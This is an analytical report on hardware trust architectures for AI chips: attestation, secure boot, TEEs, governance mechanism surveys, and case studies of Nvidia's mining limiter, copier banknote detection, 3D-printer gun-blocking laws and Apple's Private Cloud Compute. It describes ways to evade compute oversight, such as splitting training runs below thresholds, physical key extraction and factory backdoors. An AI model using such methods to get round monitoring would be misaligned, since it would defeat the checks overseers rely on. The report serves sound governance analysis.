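# Trust architectures for AI devices: can hardware guarantee that AI is used only for human wellbeing?

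## What a trust architecture is and what it would have to guarantee

A trust architecture for AI devices is a set of hardware, software and institutional arrangements that limits what people can do with a device and lets others check that the limit holds. An AI device is any hardware that runs AI models, from a data-centre processor to a phone, a laptop or a robot. Interest in the idea grew after October 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips. These controls depend on where a chip goes and who uses it after the sale. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls provide no way to check either. Proposals now range from chips that report their location to chips that stop working without a permit. The most ambitious version would be a benign-use guarantee, a hardware-based assurance that a device serves only purposes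 that do not harm people or, more strongly, only human wellbeing.

Nearly all the technical work concerns AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. These chips are a practical target because only a handful of companies design and make them, and rules for them leave almost everyone's electronics unaffected. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, partly because checks on smaller uses would intrude on consumer hardware. That scope is sensible for a treaty on the most powerful models, but it excludes phones and robots, even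 though a single robot can injure someone.

### The parts

"Trust architecture" also has a looser institutional sense, as in Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Trust Architecture* (2026), a scheme of standards and trust ratings for AI systems, institutions and countries. The narrower technical sense has eight parts.

A trust architecture starts with a rule, which has to refer to something a machine can measure. "No one may train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a safety test" qualifies because floating-point operations (FLOPs), the standard unit of AI computing, can be counted. The methods that Baker and colleagues review all apply only to rules that can be stated as measurable properties of models, data and code.

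Measurement can cover both software and activity. Software is usually measured with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the code that changes if anyone alters it. A meter measures activity by counting clock cycles, memory transfers or energy. The H100 already has counters for several of these quantities, but Nvidia meant them for debugging, and firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) can access them.

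A measurement is only as reliable as the component that takes it, and a second component that checks the first needs checking too. This chain of checks ends at the root of trust, usually a secret key and some fixed code in the chip. One definition in *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". On the H100, the root is a set of keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture. Nothing inside the device can verify these keys, so the manufacturer has to vouch for them.

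Trust spreads upwards from the root as the device starts. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give the standard account in *RFC 9334*, an attestation architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force. In their example, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the core of the operating system. No stage may alter the record of its own measurement. Secure boot also prevents software without a valid signature from starting. Since system software constrains everything the chip does afterwards, many other checks can rely on this one. The chip's vendor normally approves the software, although Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer this role to an outside verifier.

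Attestation lets someone far away learn the result. The chip produces a signed statement about its software, and a verifier compares it with a list of known-good values. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reduces verification to three checks: the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, the measurement matches a trusted reference, and a one-time number in the report is fresh, so that nobody can replay an old report. Attestation is usually paired with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor that protects code and data even from the machine's own operating system. Without that protection, an operator could pass the check and then read or alter the data while the program ran. Intel, AMD and ARM all have versions of TEEs.

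Enforcement is what happens after a check fails. It can be mild, such as a data owner declining to send the data, or severe, such as the chip slowing down or stopping. Baker and colleagues separate enforcement from verification, as is done in nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looks for violations and leaves the penalties to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. A chip that blocks forbidden jobs both verifies and enforces, which makes it more effective but also more useful to anyone who wants to abuse it.

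An audit record is a signed log of what the device did. The signatures protect against forgery, but it is harder to ensure that the log is complete, because an operator could hide activity by skipping an entry. Baker and colleagues outline a design in which permanent secure boot would force the chip to write every entry. However, nobody has yet solved the problem of recognising a model or dataset that its owner has deliberately disguised.

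The last element is the authority that can change the rule, which is whoever holds the key that signs new software or can edit the list of approved versions. The rest of the architecture enforces whatever rule this party sets. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, which encrypted voice calls but contained a back door for government agencies that could show legal authority. As O'Gara and colleagues recount, concerns about privacy and design flaws kept it from wide adoption. Later proposals often split the key so that several governments must approve a change, which makes abuse harder but doesn't guarantee that an approved change is benign.

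### One request, start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model on rented chips to read a patient's scan and draft a report. The hospital allows scans to go only to chips running version 7 of a certain diagnostic program inside a TEE. Birkholz and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a healthcare system withholds records from any computer not known to be in a good state.

When the cloud company switched the server on, fixed code in the chip verified and measured the firmware, which did the same for the next layer, and so on up to the diagnostic program. The hospital's computer now sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a report containing that number and the fingerprints of its software, signed with a key that never leaves the hardware. The hospital, or a service it relies on, then makes the three checks. If the job needs several chips, they also have to authenticate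 one another. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for accelerators to do this before exchanging data, without relying on the host computer.

Enforcement means that the scan stays in the hospital if any check fails. If all the checks pass, the hospital sends the encrypted scan, the program drafts its report inside the TEE, and the chip signs a log entry linking this input and output to version 7. When the supplier issues version 8 a month later, the authority is whoever decides whether its fingerprint goes on the approved list.

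The hospital now has good evidence that the approved program ran on genuine hardware, but none that the draft is medically right or that the patient will be better off. If an insurer sent a copy of the same scan to the same program to find a reason to cancel the patient's cover, every measurement, signature and log entry would look just as good. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and leave it to whoever writes the policy to define "good".

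### Five kinds of property

A rule can limit where a device is, how much it computes, which software it runs, what kind of work it does, or the purpose and effect of that work. Enforcing these rules gets harder roughly in that order.

Physics limits how much a chip's location can be faked. The chip answers a signed challenge from a server at a known place, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the two.

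Chips can count the computation they perform, but totaling it is hard when a developer splits one job among many providers. Each piece can then stay below a reporting threshold. Ansari describes a RAND calculation in which the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP.

Attestation identifies only which software is running. The people who approved that software have to judge whether it is any good.

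The kind of work is harder to verify because the verifier has to interpret what it observes. O'Gara and colleagues divide the task into workload classification, such as telling AI training apart from weather modelling, and detailed verification, such as checking whether the training data included material on weapons and whether the developer ran the safety tests. Ansari reports classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That figure comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

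Each guarantee further down the list requires the verifier to know more about the world beyond the chip, and verifying purpose and effect requires it to know nearly everything. Products do not follow this order exactly. Commercial chips already attest to their software, for instance, while an operation counter that an owner cannot falsify has not got past the design stage.

### Why a chip cannot read wellbeing

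Let *x* stand for everything a device can observe about a job: the code, the inputs, the time, the place, and the customer's credentials. Any automatic check is a function *f*(*x*) whose output is "allow" or "block". If two jobs have the same *x*, but one will help people and the other will hurt them, the check must return the same output for both. It therefore either blocks the good use, which is a false positive, or allows the harmful one. Making the chip more secure does not change this, because the device still cannot observe what distinguishes the two jobs.

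Such pairs are easy to find. A program that predicts how poisonous a molecule is does the same arithmetic whether a chemist wants to discard the poisonous candidates or keep them. A system that picks out one face in a crowd can find a lost child or a dissident. The effects also come after the computation has finished. The draft report in the hospital helps the patient only if a doctor reads it properly, and by then the chip has moved on to another job.

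One reply is to enlarge *x* by asking more questions. Among the 20 mechanisms in Ansari's survey, the know-your-customer rule comes closest to checking purpose. Under this rule, a cloud company records who its clients are and what they say they want the computing for. That can help, but the device then relies on a human statement, and the check is only as reliable as the person who made or examined that statement. More questions also mean more surveillance, and Ansari considers perfect privacy and perfect verification fundamentally in tension.

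Even people who share all the facts disagree about assisted dying, weapons for a country under attack, and how far police may watch a crowd. An engineer who has to build a definition of wellbeing into a chip must choose a side in each dispute or let an authority choose, and the chip then enforces that choice.

The technical literature mostly does not try to solve this problem. Baker and colleagues warn that a rule about FLOP or test scores may not capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities, and they treat writing good rules as a separate, unsolved task. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), on the identity of AI agents inside companies, argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough to govern it.

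Rules can be useful even when they only approximate the goal. A speed limit is a crude stand-in for road safety, but it still saves lives. Some requests to an AI model are clearly harmful, though software that screens them will block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. Mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but a person still has to write the specification, which may also only approximate wellbeing. An architecture can therefore guarantee a stand-in for wellbeing, and an honest description of the guarantee would specify what that stand-in is.

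### Who might cheat

A guarantee also has to specify which attacker it protects against. One kind is an outsider who attacks over a network, without physical access to the machine. Ordinary computer security is designed for this attacker, and signed software and encryption stop such attacks fairly well.

A device is hardest to secure against an owner who has physical access to it. Chip security has historically protected the user's secrets from other people, but O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip that restricts its user must be designed with the user in mind as a possible attacker. An owner has time and tools, and can work unobserved. Ansari judges that commercially available equipment is enough to disturb the voltage at the moment the chip checks a licence, or to work out a key from tiny changes in power consumption. A stolen key is especially damaging because the owner can load it onto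 another machine and use it to sign any statement, true or false, and the verifier will find the signature valid. Manufacturers do not claim that current products stop such physical attacks. The H100's protections were a response to the risks of shared cloud computers, and Ansari cites a RAND report that finds they do not defend the chip's operation against physical attack. *BARE-AI* (2026), which proposes on-chip monitors to detect tampering with a model's stored values, also excludes physical probing from its scope.

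Secure hardware has a mixed record even when it doesn't have to withstand a well-equipped owner. Baker and colleagues describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020 despite its high certification, and they cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its and AMD's protective technologies. The iPhone is some evidence in hardware's favor. People often broke its secure boot in the early and mid 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date.

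Manufacturers pose a different kind of threat because they supply the root of trust. *BARE-AI* concedes that a malicious circuit inserted during design or fabrication could bypass any monitor on the same chip. The manufacturer normally also vouches for the chip, so the verifier has no higher authority to check with.

States can hold all these positions at once. They may own the chips, control the factory and run laboratories that edit circuits with ion beams. Ansari doubts that even a state could edit thousands of chips one at a time, and worries more about a back door added at the factory, which would affect a whole production run. Ansari's follow-up survey, *Beyond Training* (2026), finds commercial technology behind 15 of 20 mechanisms for governing AI models in use, but rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

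### Tamper-resistant and tamper-evident

Two standards of physical security follow from this. In O'Gara and colleagues' definitions, tamper-resistant hardware makes interference too expensive for some attackers but not all, while tamper-evident hardware ensures that an inspector can notice an attack quickly and cheaply, but does not prevent it. (Tamper-proof hardware would stop every relevant attacker, and few engineers promise that.) Tamper evidence is the cheaper standard, but it works only if someone inspects the hardware at times the owner cannot predict and the owner minds being caught. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale that distinguishes attackers who give up if discovery is likely, those who spend heavily to stay hidden, and those who do not care who knows. Tamper evidence does not deter the last group unless a penalty follows.

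Ansari's April 2026 survey is the fullest attempt to assess how much of this exists. It sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring (seven), verification (six) and enforcement (seven), and rates each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" means the mechanism still needs engineering but no basic research. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means there is no clear way to build it. A mechanism with easier and harder versions can appear more than once.

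| Rating | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing data; workload classification with cooperative users; power monitoring; trade data | Physical inspection | Cloud access control; export controls; licensing through reports |
| Near-term | Workload classification against evasion; know-your-customer rules; location by software; chip registry | Remote attestation with commercial TEEs | External limits on cluster size; controls on chip production |
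| Requires R&D | Operation counting on the chip | Attestation of workloads in TEEs; proof of training; claims from a separate guarantee processor; attestation that withstands states | Off-switches in hardware; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Joint cryptographic control of training by several parties | Networking limits on the chip; remote disablement, politically |

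Some form of the mechanism is deployable now in four of the seven monitoring cases, three of the seven enforcement cases and one of the six verification cases. The survey's text would add a fourth enforcement case, since it also rates restrictions on chipmaking equipment as deployable. The one deployable verification mechanism is in-person site inspection. None of the deployable mechanisms requires a new chip feature; they rely on bills, meters, customs records, inspectors and law. The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would most need, such as tamper-resistant counting and hardware off-switches, are rated less ready. Ansari repeats an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough. Ansari alone made the ratings, based on published work and without a panel of experts, and took the more cautious view where sources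 disagreed.

Ansari concludes from the threat analysis that governance hardware does not need to be tamper-proof. It needs to make cheating cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance, and to ensure that cheating by states leaves evidence inspectors can find later, by examining sampled chips or spotting gaps in a registry. The model is the IAEA, which combines accounts of declared nuclear material with site visits, remote surveillance and environmental samples, but does not physically stop a country from cheating.

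The argument is persuasive that a seal can show whether anyone has interfered with a meter, but weaker on whether the meter can record what inspectors need to know. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that in a data centre they would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted computations from prohibited ones. Inspection also requires a manageable number of sites. Inspectors can visit large data centres but not every phone, laptop and household robot, and those devices are only as resistant to tampering by their owners as the maker was willing to pay for.

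## Graphics cards, copiers and 3D printers built to refuse one use

A benign-use guarantee would have to cover every harmful use of a device, whereas some ordinary products are built to refuse only a single use. Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they mined cryptocurrency, copiers are built to block copying of banknotes, and New York and California have passed laws meant to produce 3D printers that will not make guns. Owners can experiment on all of these devices in private, and some of the restrictions have held up much better than others.

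### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021 gamers were competing with cryptocurrency miners for scarce graphics cards. Ethereum was the most profitable currency to mine on them. Its miners repeated a prescribed calculation, and each attempt, called a hash, had a small chance of earning a reward. A card's income therefore rose in proportion to its hash rate, the number of attempts it made per second.

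On 18 February 2021 Nvidia announced that its next card, the RTX 3060, would mine Ethereum at about half speed. Wuebbling (2021) explained in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the company wanted its GeForce cards to end up with gamers. The same post introduced a separate line of processors without graphics capabilities for professional miners. The limiter split one market into two, which presumably suited Nvidia as well as its gaming customers. Nvidia also wrote the rule, built the enforcement and controlled the updates, so it needed no outside party's agreement.

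The limiter worked through the driver, the software a computer uses to operate the card. The driver checked for specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate when it found them. According to IT Pro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*, it reacted only to that algorithm and close relatives. *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* (Tyson, 2021) recounts that some reports in the first weeks mistakenly described a hack when miners were collecting a different coin.

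Nvidia's real concern was who bought the cards, and it used the mining algorithm as a proxy for that. A gamer who mined overnight to pay for the card faced the same restriction as a warehouse full of mining machines. The algorithm was still an unusually good proxy, because few jobs on a general-purpose chip are as uniform as Ethereum mining. Every miner had to run the same public algorithm, since the network would reject the result of any other, so a miner could not switch to a calculation that looked different and still get paid.

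Nvidia also had more control over the device than most rule-makers can expect to have. Its spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo told a sceptical journalist that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes him as saying that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter. This resembles secure boot, in that the parts check one another before the card runs normally.

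The card went on sale on 25 February. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia accidentally disabled the limiter in some configurations by publishing a developer driver that contained internal code for removing it. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* reported that one card ran at just under 22 million hashes per second with the old driver and just under 42 million with the new one, with nothing else changed. The handshake did not block the driver because it was genuine Nvidia software. A signature shows who issued software, and in this case the issuer had made the mistake. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* called it a real-world example of a security system being only as strong as its weakest link. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally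 Deactivated* reported that other sites were already hosting copies.

Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that a later driver restored the limiter. From May 2021 Nvidia also sold "Lite Hash Rate" versions of nearly all the cards in the series. The exception was the RTX 3090. TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked* says Nvidia considered that card too expensive to attract miners.

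In August 2021, within about three months of the revised limiter's introduction, the mining software company NiceHash announced a way to reach 70% of full speed, which earned miners about 40% more than the limiter allowed. On 7 May 2022 it announced 100% on all but two of the restricted models, and TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* notes that independent testers confirmed it. Within weeks the remaining two models reached about 90%, according to Club386's *NiceHash LHRv3 unlock sets free GeForce RTX 3050 and RTX 3080 12GB*. The scheme lasted a little over 14 months from the first card's launch to the full unlock, and was only partly effective for the last nine.

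It is unclear whether the limiter got more cards to gamers. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) notes that card prices were already falling when the full unlock arrived, and too many other things affected prices in those years to isolate the limiter's effect. Timing also helped Nvidia. TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* observed that Ethereum was expected to abandon mining soon, and it did so in September 2022. The limiter therefore reduced miners' income for most of the period in which it mattered. A company that needs only a year's delay might call that a success, but the limiter was a poor guarantee. Nvidia controlled the chip, the firmware and the driver, yet could not hold back one fixed, public algorithm for a year and a half.

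### Copiers that recognise banknotes

Good colour copiers gave central banks a similar problem in the 1990s, but the banks, unlike Nvidia, had the advantage of designing what the machine has to recognise. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small circles that looks like decoration but keeps the same relative spacing wherever it appears. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed it in 2002 after a copier refused to copy euro notes, and named it the EURion constellation because it reminded him of Orion. A copier that detects the pattern refuses the job or spoils the copy. A group of central banks later developed a separate detection system for scanners, printers and image-editing programs, and Adobe built it into Photoshop in 2003. The banks keep its workings secret, so a software company that installs it has to trust the code without knowing how it works.

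The central bank puts a mark on its banknotes that a copier can detect, so the copier does not have to work out why anyone wants a picture of one. In the notation of the previous section, the mark adds a signal that nearly settles the answer to *x*, the facts a device can observe. A forger cannot easily avoid this signal, because copying a genuine note also copies the mark.

Even so, the machine detects only the banknote and cannot determine whether the copy is illegal. US law allows colour illustrations of banknotes if they are one-sided and much larger or smaller than the real note, but a publisher who scans a note to make one can be blocked just as a counterfeiter would be. Central banks can accept this because few people have a good reason to reproduce money in high quality, and those who do can request an image. The check also doesn't stop serious forgers who use printing presses. Central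 banks say little publicly about how well it works, so the best available evidence is that they and the manufacturers have maintained it for more than two decades.

### 3D printers that would recognise guns

Designs for illegal guns carry no such mark, but in 2026 several US states considered laws that would require 3D printers to recognise guns and refuse to print them. The laws target "ghost guns", homemade weapons without serial numbers that police struggle to trace. Lieb (2026), in *‘It’s not going to work’*, reports that federal authorities received nearly 27,500 privately made guns linked to crimes in 2023, up from about 1,600 six years earlier, but these figures do not count 3D-printed guns separately. Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored California's bill, found that recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, according to the California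 Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026).

New York acted first, with a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 May as part of the state budget, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. The statute, New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), gives a working group of experts a year to recommend minimum standards, after which a state agency has nine months to write the rules. A ban on selling printers without blocking technology takes effect a year after that, realistically in 2029 at the earliest. If the working group decides the technology is not feasible, the state does not have to write any rules until the group changes its mind. The law covers machines that cut material away as well as those that build objects up in layers.

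California's Assembly Bill 2047 became law on 26 September, one of ten gun bills listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). Its sales ban depends on a standard from ASTM International, a private standards organisation. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology and whether that standard shows the technology is feasible. If both are true, the department has up to two years to issue its own requirements, and the ban follows a year later. A standard found at the first check could therefore lead to a ban as late as mid-2030. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) concludes that the central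 requirement may never take effect.

Washington considered the strictest version. Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2321* (2026) would have required, from July 2027, blocking that even "a user with significant technical skill" could not defeat. Manufacturers would have had to vouch for it under penalty of perjury. The bill never left committee, and BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) records it as dead on 12 March. The governor instead signed House Bill 2320, which Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls* describes as centred on the maker's intent, with little effect on normal printing. Colorado also chose to regulate people, with a new law covering those who knowingly print potentially working guns or components, according to Thubron's *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*. By December 2026, two states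 had laws aimed at the printer itself, but neither yet required manufacturers to install anything.

The technical difficulty starts with how a printer works. A user begins with a design file that describes a three-dimensional shape. A program called a slicer divides the shape into thin layers and converts them into movement instructions. The printer follows these with "no overall idea of what it is printing", in the words of EFF's *Print Blocking Won't Work* (2026). (The EFF, or Electronic Frontier Foundation, is a digital rights group that opposes the laws.)

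Washington's bill described three ways to add a check. The printer's firmware could examine the movement instructions, which keeps the check inside the machine but requires the firmware to reconstruct the shape from a list of movements. A manufacturer could instead put the check in its own slicer and make the printer refuse jobs from any other program. A looser option would let the printer accept jobs from several approved slicers, each authenticated by a digital watermark or something similar. This is close to attestation, with the printer as the verifier. Checking in the slicer lets the software examine the whole shape, but it ties owners to approved programs. Thubron reports that critics worry such mandates would threaten the open-source firmware many hobbyists use.

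Wherever the check runs, it has to identify which shapes are guns, either by comparing each file with a library of known gun designs or by using software trained to recognise gun parts more generally. New York authorises a library that could include scans of seized weapons. The library would itself be a collection of gun blueprints, and the statute requires safeguards against leaks and misuse.

Supporters have a reasonable case that this much is possible. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, told Lieb the concept was a bit like a phone app that identifies flowers from a photo. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, a company that develops shape-search software, said geometric search was mature and ready for the job. Physna has an obvious commercial interest, but software that finds similar shapes does exist. Washington's bill also explicitly allowed for an algorithm with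 a less than perfect success rate. The June version of California's bill called for standards on both false positives and missed guns, while ruling out a zero-miss requirement. The final law leaves acceptable error rates to the future standards.

The sponsors' best argument is that blocking could stop people who cannot legally buy a gun, such as children and convicted felons, from downloading a design and printing one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the California bill, calls this an "upstream" approach. Many of these people are not engineers, and a filter that recognises only the most popular files might still stop someone who knows only how to press "print". It would do much less against a determined maker. Everytown cites the discovery of 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose, and someone that committed might well look for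 a way around the filter.

Even some of the laws' supporters doubt they will work. Bill Decker, chair of the Association of 3D Printing, which backs both the New York and the California measures, told Lieb that "it's not going to work" and called the effort a political statement. He expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) sees the same problem in copy protection for music and films, where companies try to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one specific thing.

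The most important objection is that harmless objects can look like gun parts. Rory Mir of the EFF gives the examples of pipes and an S-shaped wall hanger, which might resemble the small part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, goes further, arguing that reliable detection is impossible because weapon parts often have the same geometry as other parts. His best example is a model of a hand drill. Chultarsky and Stevenson can both be right, since software may be very good at finding objects that resemble gun parts even though resemblance is weak evidence that someone is making a gun.

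New York's definition of illegal parts includes any part "designed and intended" to convert a weapon into a machine gun, but no file format records the author's intent. Both New York and California also make exemptions that depend on facts about the user, which cannot be determined from the file. California exempts printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, since a film studio may want something that looks exactly like a gun. New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) lets licensed gunsmiths buy an unrestricted printer after the attorney general has checked their licences.

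### Why some refusals last longer

The banknote check is the easiest to build because whoever controls the design of the banknotes wants it to work. A planted marker can settle a case that inference would leave uncertain, but only if the people the rule targets cannot get the object without the marker. Nobody added a marker to Ethereum mining for Nvidia's benefit, but the network came fairly close to providing one by requiring every miner to run the same recognisable algorithm. A gun designer faces no such requirement and has good reason to avoid recognition. A harmful AI job is more like the gun, because the people running it choose its form and will not label it.

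A marker also reduces the need for updates. Central banks can print the same pattern on each new series of notes, so a copier that has never been online can recognise money designed after it was built. A library of gun designs starts to go out of date immediately. Washington's bill required the attorney general to update the database at least once a year, but a printer that never connects wouldn't receive the updates. Fabbaloo notes that some manufacturers are legally required to work offline because their designs are sensitive. Sending every file to a remote service would also expose other people's private work. Central updates can also remove a restriction by mistake, as happened when Nvidia released a driver that removed its limiter through the same channel that let it repair the limiter.

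Owners also differ in how much they gain by removing the limit. An Ethereum miner could nearly double the daily income from each card they already owned, which made it worthwhile for a company like NiceHash to do the difficult work once and distribute the result to everyone. Most copier owners would gain nothing from copying money, and a would-be forger would still need convincing paper and the note's other security features.

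3D printers fall somewhere in between. Few owners want to make a gun, but many would want to remove a filter that rejected their wall hangers or tied them to one company's slicer. If they found a bypass, anyone could use it. The June version of California's bill would have made it a misdemeanour to disable the blocking with intent to manufacture firearms, but the final law dropped that offence. The law also does not require owners to modify the printers they already have, and Lieb cites an industry estimate of more than three million printers worldwide.

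## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and public checking of software

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in June 2024. This server system handles requests to Apple's AI that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. PCC restricts the company that runs the machines, unlike Nvidia's mining limiter and the proposed printer filters, which restrict the people who buy a device. It also goes further than its main rivals in letting outsiders check which software those machines run.

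Before a server can summarise an email, the phone has to send it the email. Encryption protects the email on the way, but the model needs readable text. Computing on encrypted data is possible, but only for simple tasks. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, the security firm NCC Group's audit of a Google system similar to Apple's, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) estimate that modern AI needs millions to billions of times more computation than those tasks.

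The readable text is therefore on somebody else's computer. A cloud company can promise not to keep it, but Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that outsiders usually cannot check. A new version of the service might start logging sensitive data, or an engineer might copy some while fixing an outage.

Apple set five requirements for Private Cloud Compute. The servers must use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards. Technical limits, not just company policy, must enforce this. Apple's staff must have no privileged access, even during an emergency. An attacker must not be able to target one person's data without attacking the whole system. Outside researchers must be able to verify these guarantees and confirm that the live servers run the software they inspected.

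### What happens to a request

Private Cloud Compute's root of trust is its server hardware, which Apple starts checking at the factory. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. Several Apple teams check the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors them. Apple then issues a certificate for keys held in the server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that iPhones also have.

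When the server starts, secure boot allows only code signed by Apple to run. The Secure Enclave loads a list of permitted programs, and nobody can change that list while the server is running. The server can then attest to the software it is running.

The phone sends a request to Private Cloud Compute (PCC) only if its own model cannot handle it. A load balancer selects a small group of servers for the phone without receiving information that identifies the user. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its software measurements with a public log of approved software. It then sends the request only to servers that pass both checks, encrypted so that only they can read it. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and an anonymous token proves that the device may use the service.

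The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It also periodically recycles the memory it used, in case any data remains there. Each time the server restarts, the Secure Enclave generates a new random encryption key for the data disk and discards the old one, which makes any leftover files unreadable.

The phone receives no direct proof of this deletion. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that cryptography alone cannot force a server to delete data, so the software has to do it. The phone can tell which software the server is running, but researchers have to examine that software to determine whether it deletes the data.

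### How the log exposes a secret change

A transparency log is a public list that its operator can add to but cannot secretly edit. PCC's log contains the measurements of every software release. Logs of this kind usually use a Merkle tree, in which a computer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. For four entries, this final hash, called the root, is

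H( H(H(a), H(b)), H(H(c), H(d)) ).

The operator signs the root. Changing any old entry would change the root, so anyone who kept an earlier copy of the root could detect the edit. A phone can quickly confirm that *b* is in the list using only the hash of *a* and the combined hash of *c* and *d*. For a list of a million entries, it needs about 20 hashes. A similar short proof shows that a longer list still contains everything in an older one.

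If Apple ran a version of PCC that secretly copied messages, the changed code would have a different measurement. If Apple left that measurement out of the log, phones would not use the server, and if Apple added it, the entry would stay there for everyone to see. Apple could try showing a false log to one targeted phone, but that phone's signed root would not match everyone else's. Apple's rules for a different kind of log, which records website certificates, forbid operators from showing conflicting versions to different people.

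The log lets outsiders detect a change to the software but doesn't prevent one. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging its measurements. Until then, outsiders can tell from the hash that something changed but not what, so a harmful release could in principle handle requests for weeks before they could examine it.

### What researchers can inspect, and what they have found

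In October 2024 Apple let anyone examine the system. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a technical guide, source code for some key components, and a Virtual Research Environment that runs the server software on a Mac. Researchers can use this environment to check the log, download each release, and modify or debug it. Rewards range from $50,000 for an accidental disclosure of data to $1 million for a remote attack that runs any code with any privileges. Extracting a user's request data from the protected system can earn $250,000.

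The programme has found at least one serious flaw. In *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the security company Sentry describes how one of its researchers used the environment to discover that an attacker could write files with full administrator rights while a server was starting. The attack altered configuration data that the software checks did not cover, so the server could behave differently while still running approved programs. According to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Could Let Attackers Write Files as Root* (2026), the attack exposed details such as the timing and length of requests, but not the full text of prompts. Apple paid $150,000 for the finding and has fixed the flaw. There is no public evidence that anyone exploited it.

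Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices. They confirmed that the devices use PCC's published protocol and found no sign that answers depended on a user's earlier requests. However, single-use tokens worked between two and five times, and the servers skipped a signature check in Apple's published code. These faults did not expose anyone's prompts, but they show that the live service can differ from its documentation. Apple responded by clarifying the documentation but left the protocol and the checks unchanged.

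A more basic difficulty is that outsiders cannot rebuild PCC's programs from source code and compare the result with what Apple runs. They have to analyse compiled programs, from which Apple has removed the labels that would make them easier to read, so few people can understand the software even though everyone can obtain it. Dittmar and colleagues also found that the phone does not tell users when it sends a request to the cloud and has no setting that keeps all requests on the device.

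Apple also commissions outside audits of how it prepares and protects the servers, and publishes a new report each quarter. The latest covers the year to April 2026. Apple says that the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services themselves.

### Apple's move to Google's servers

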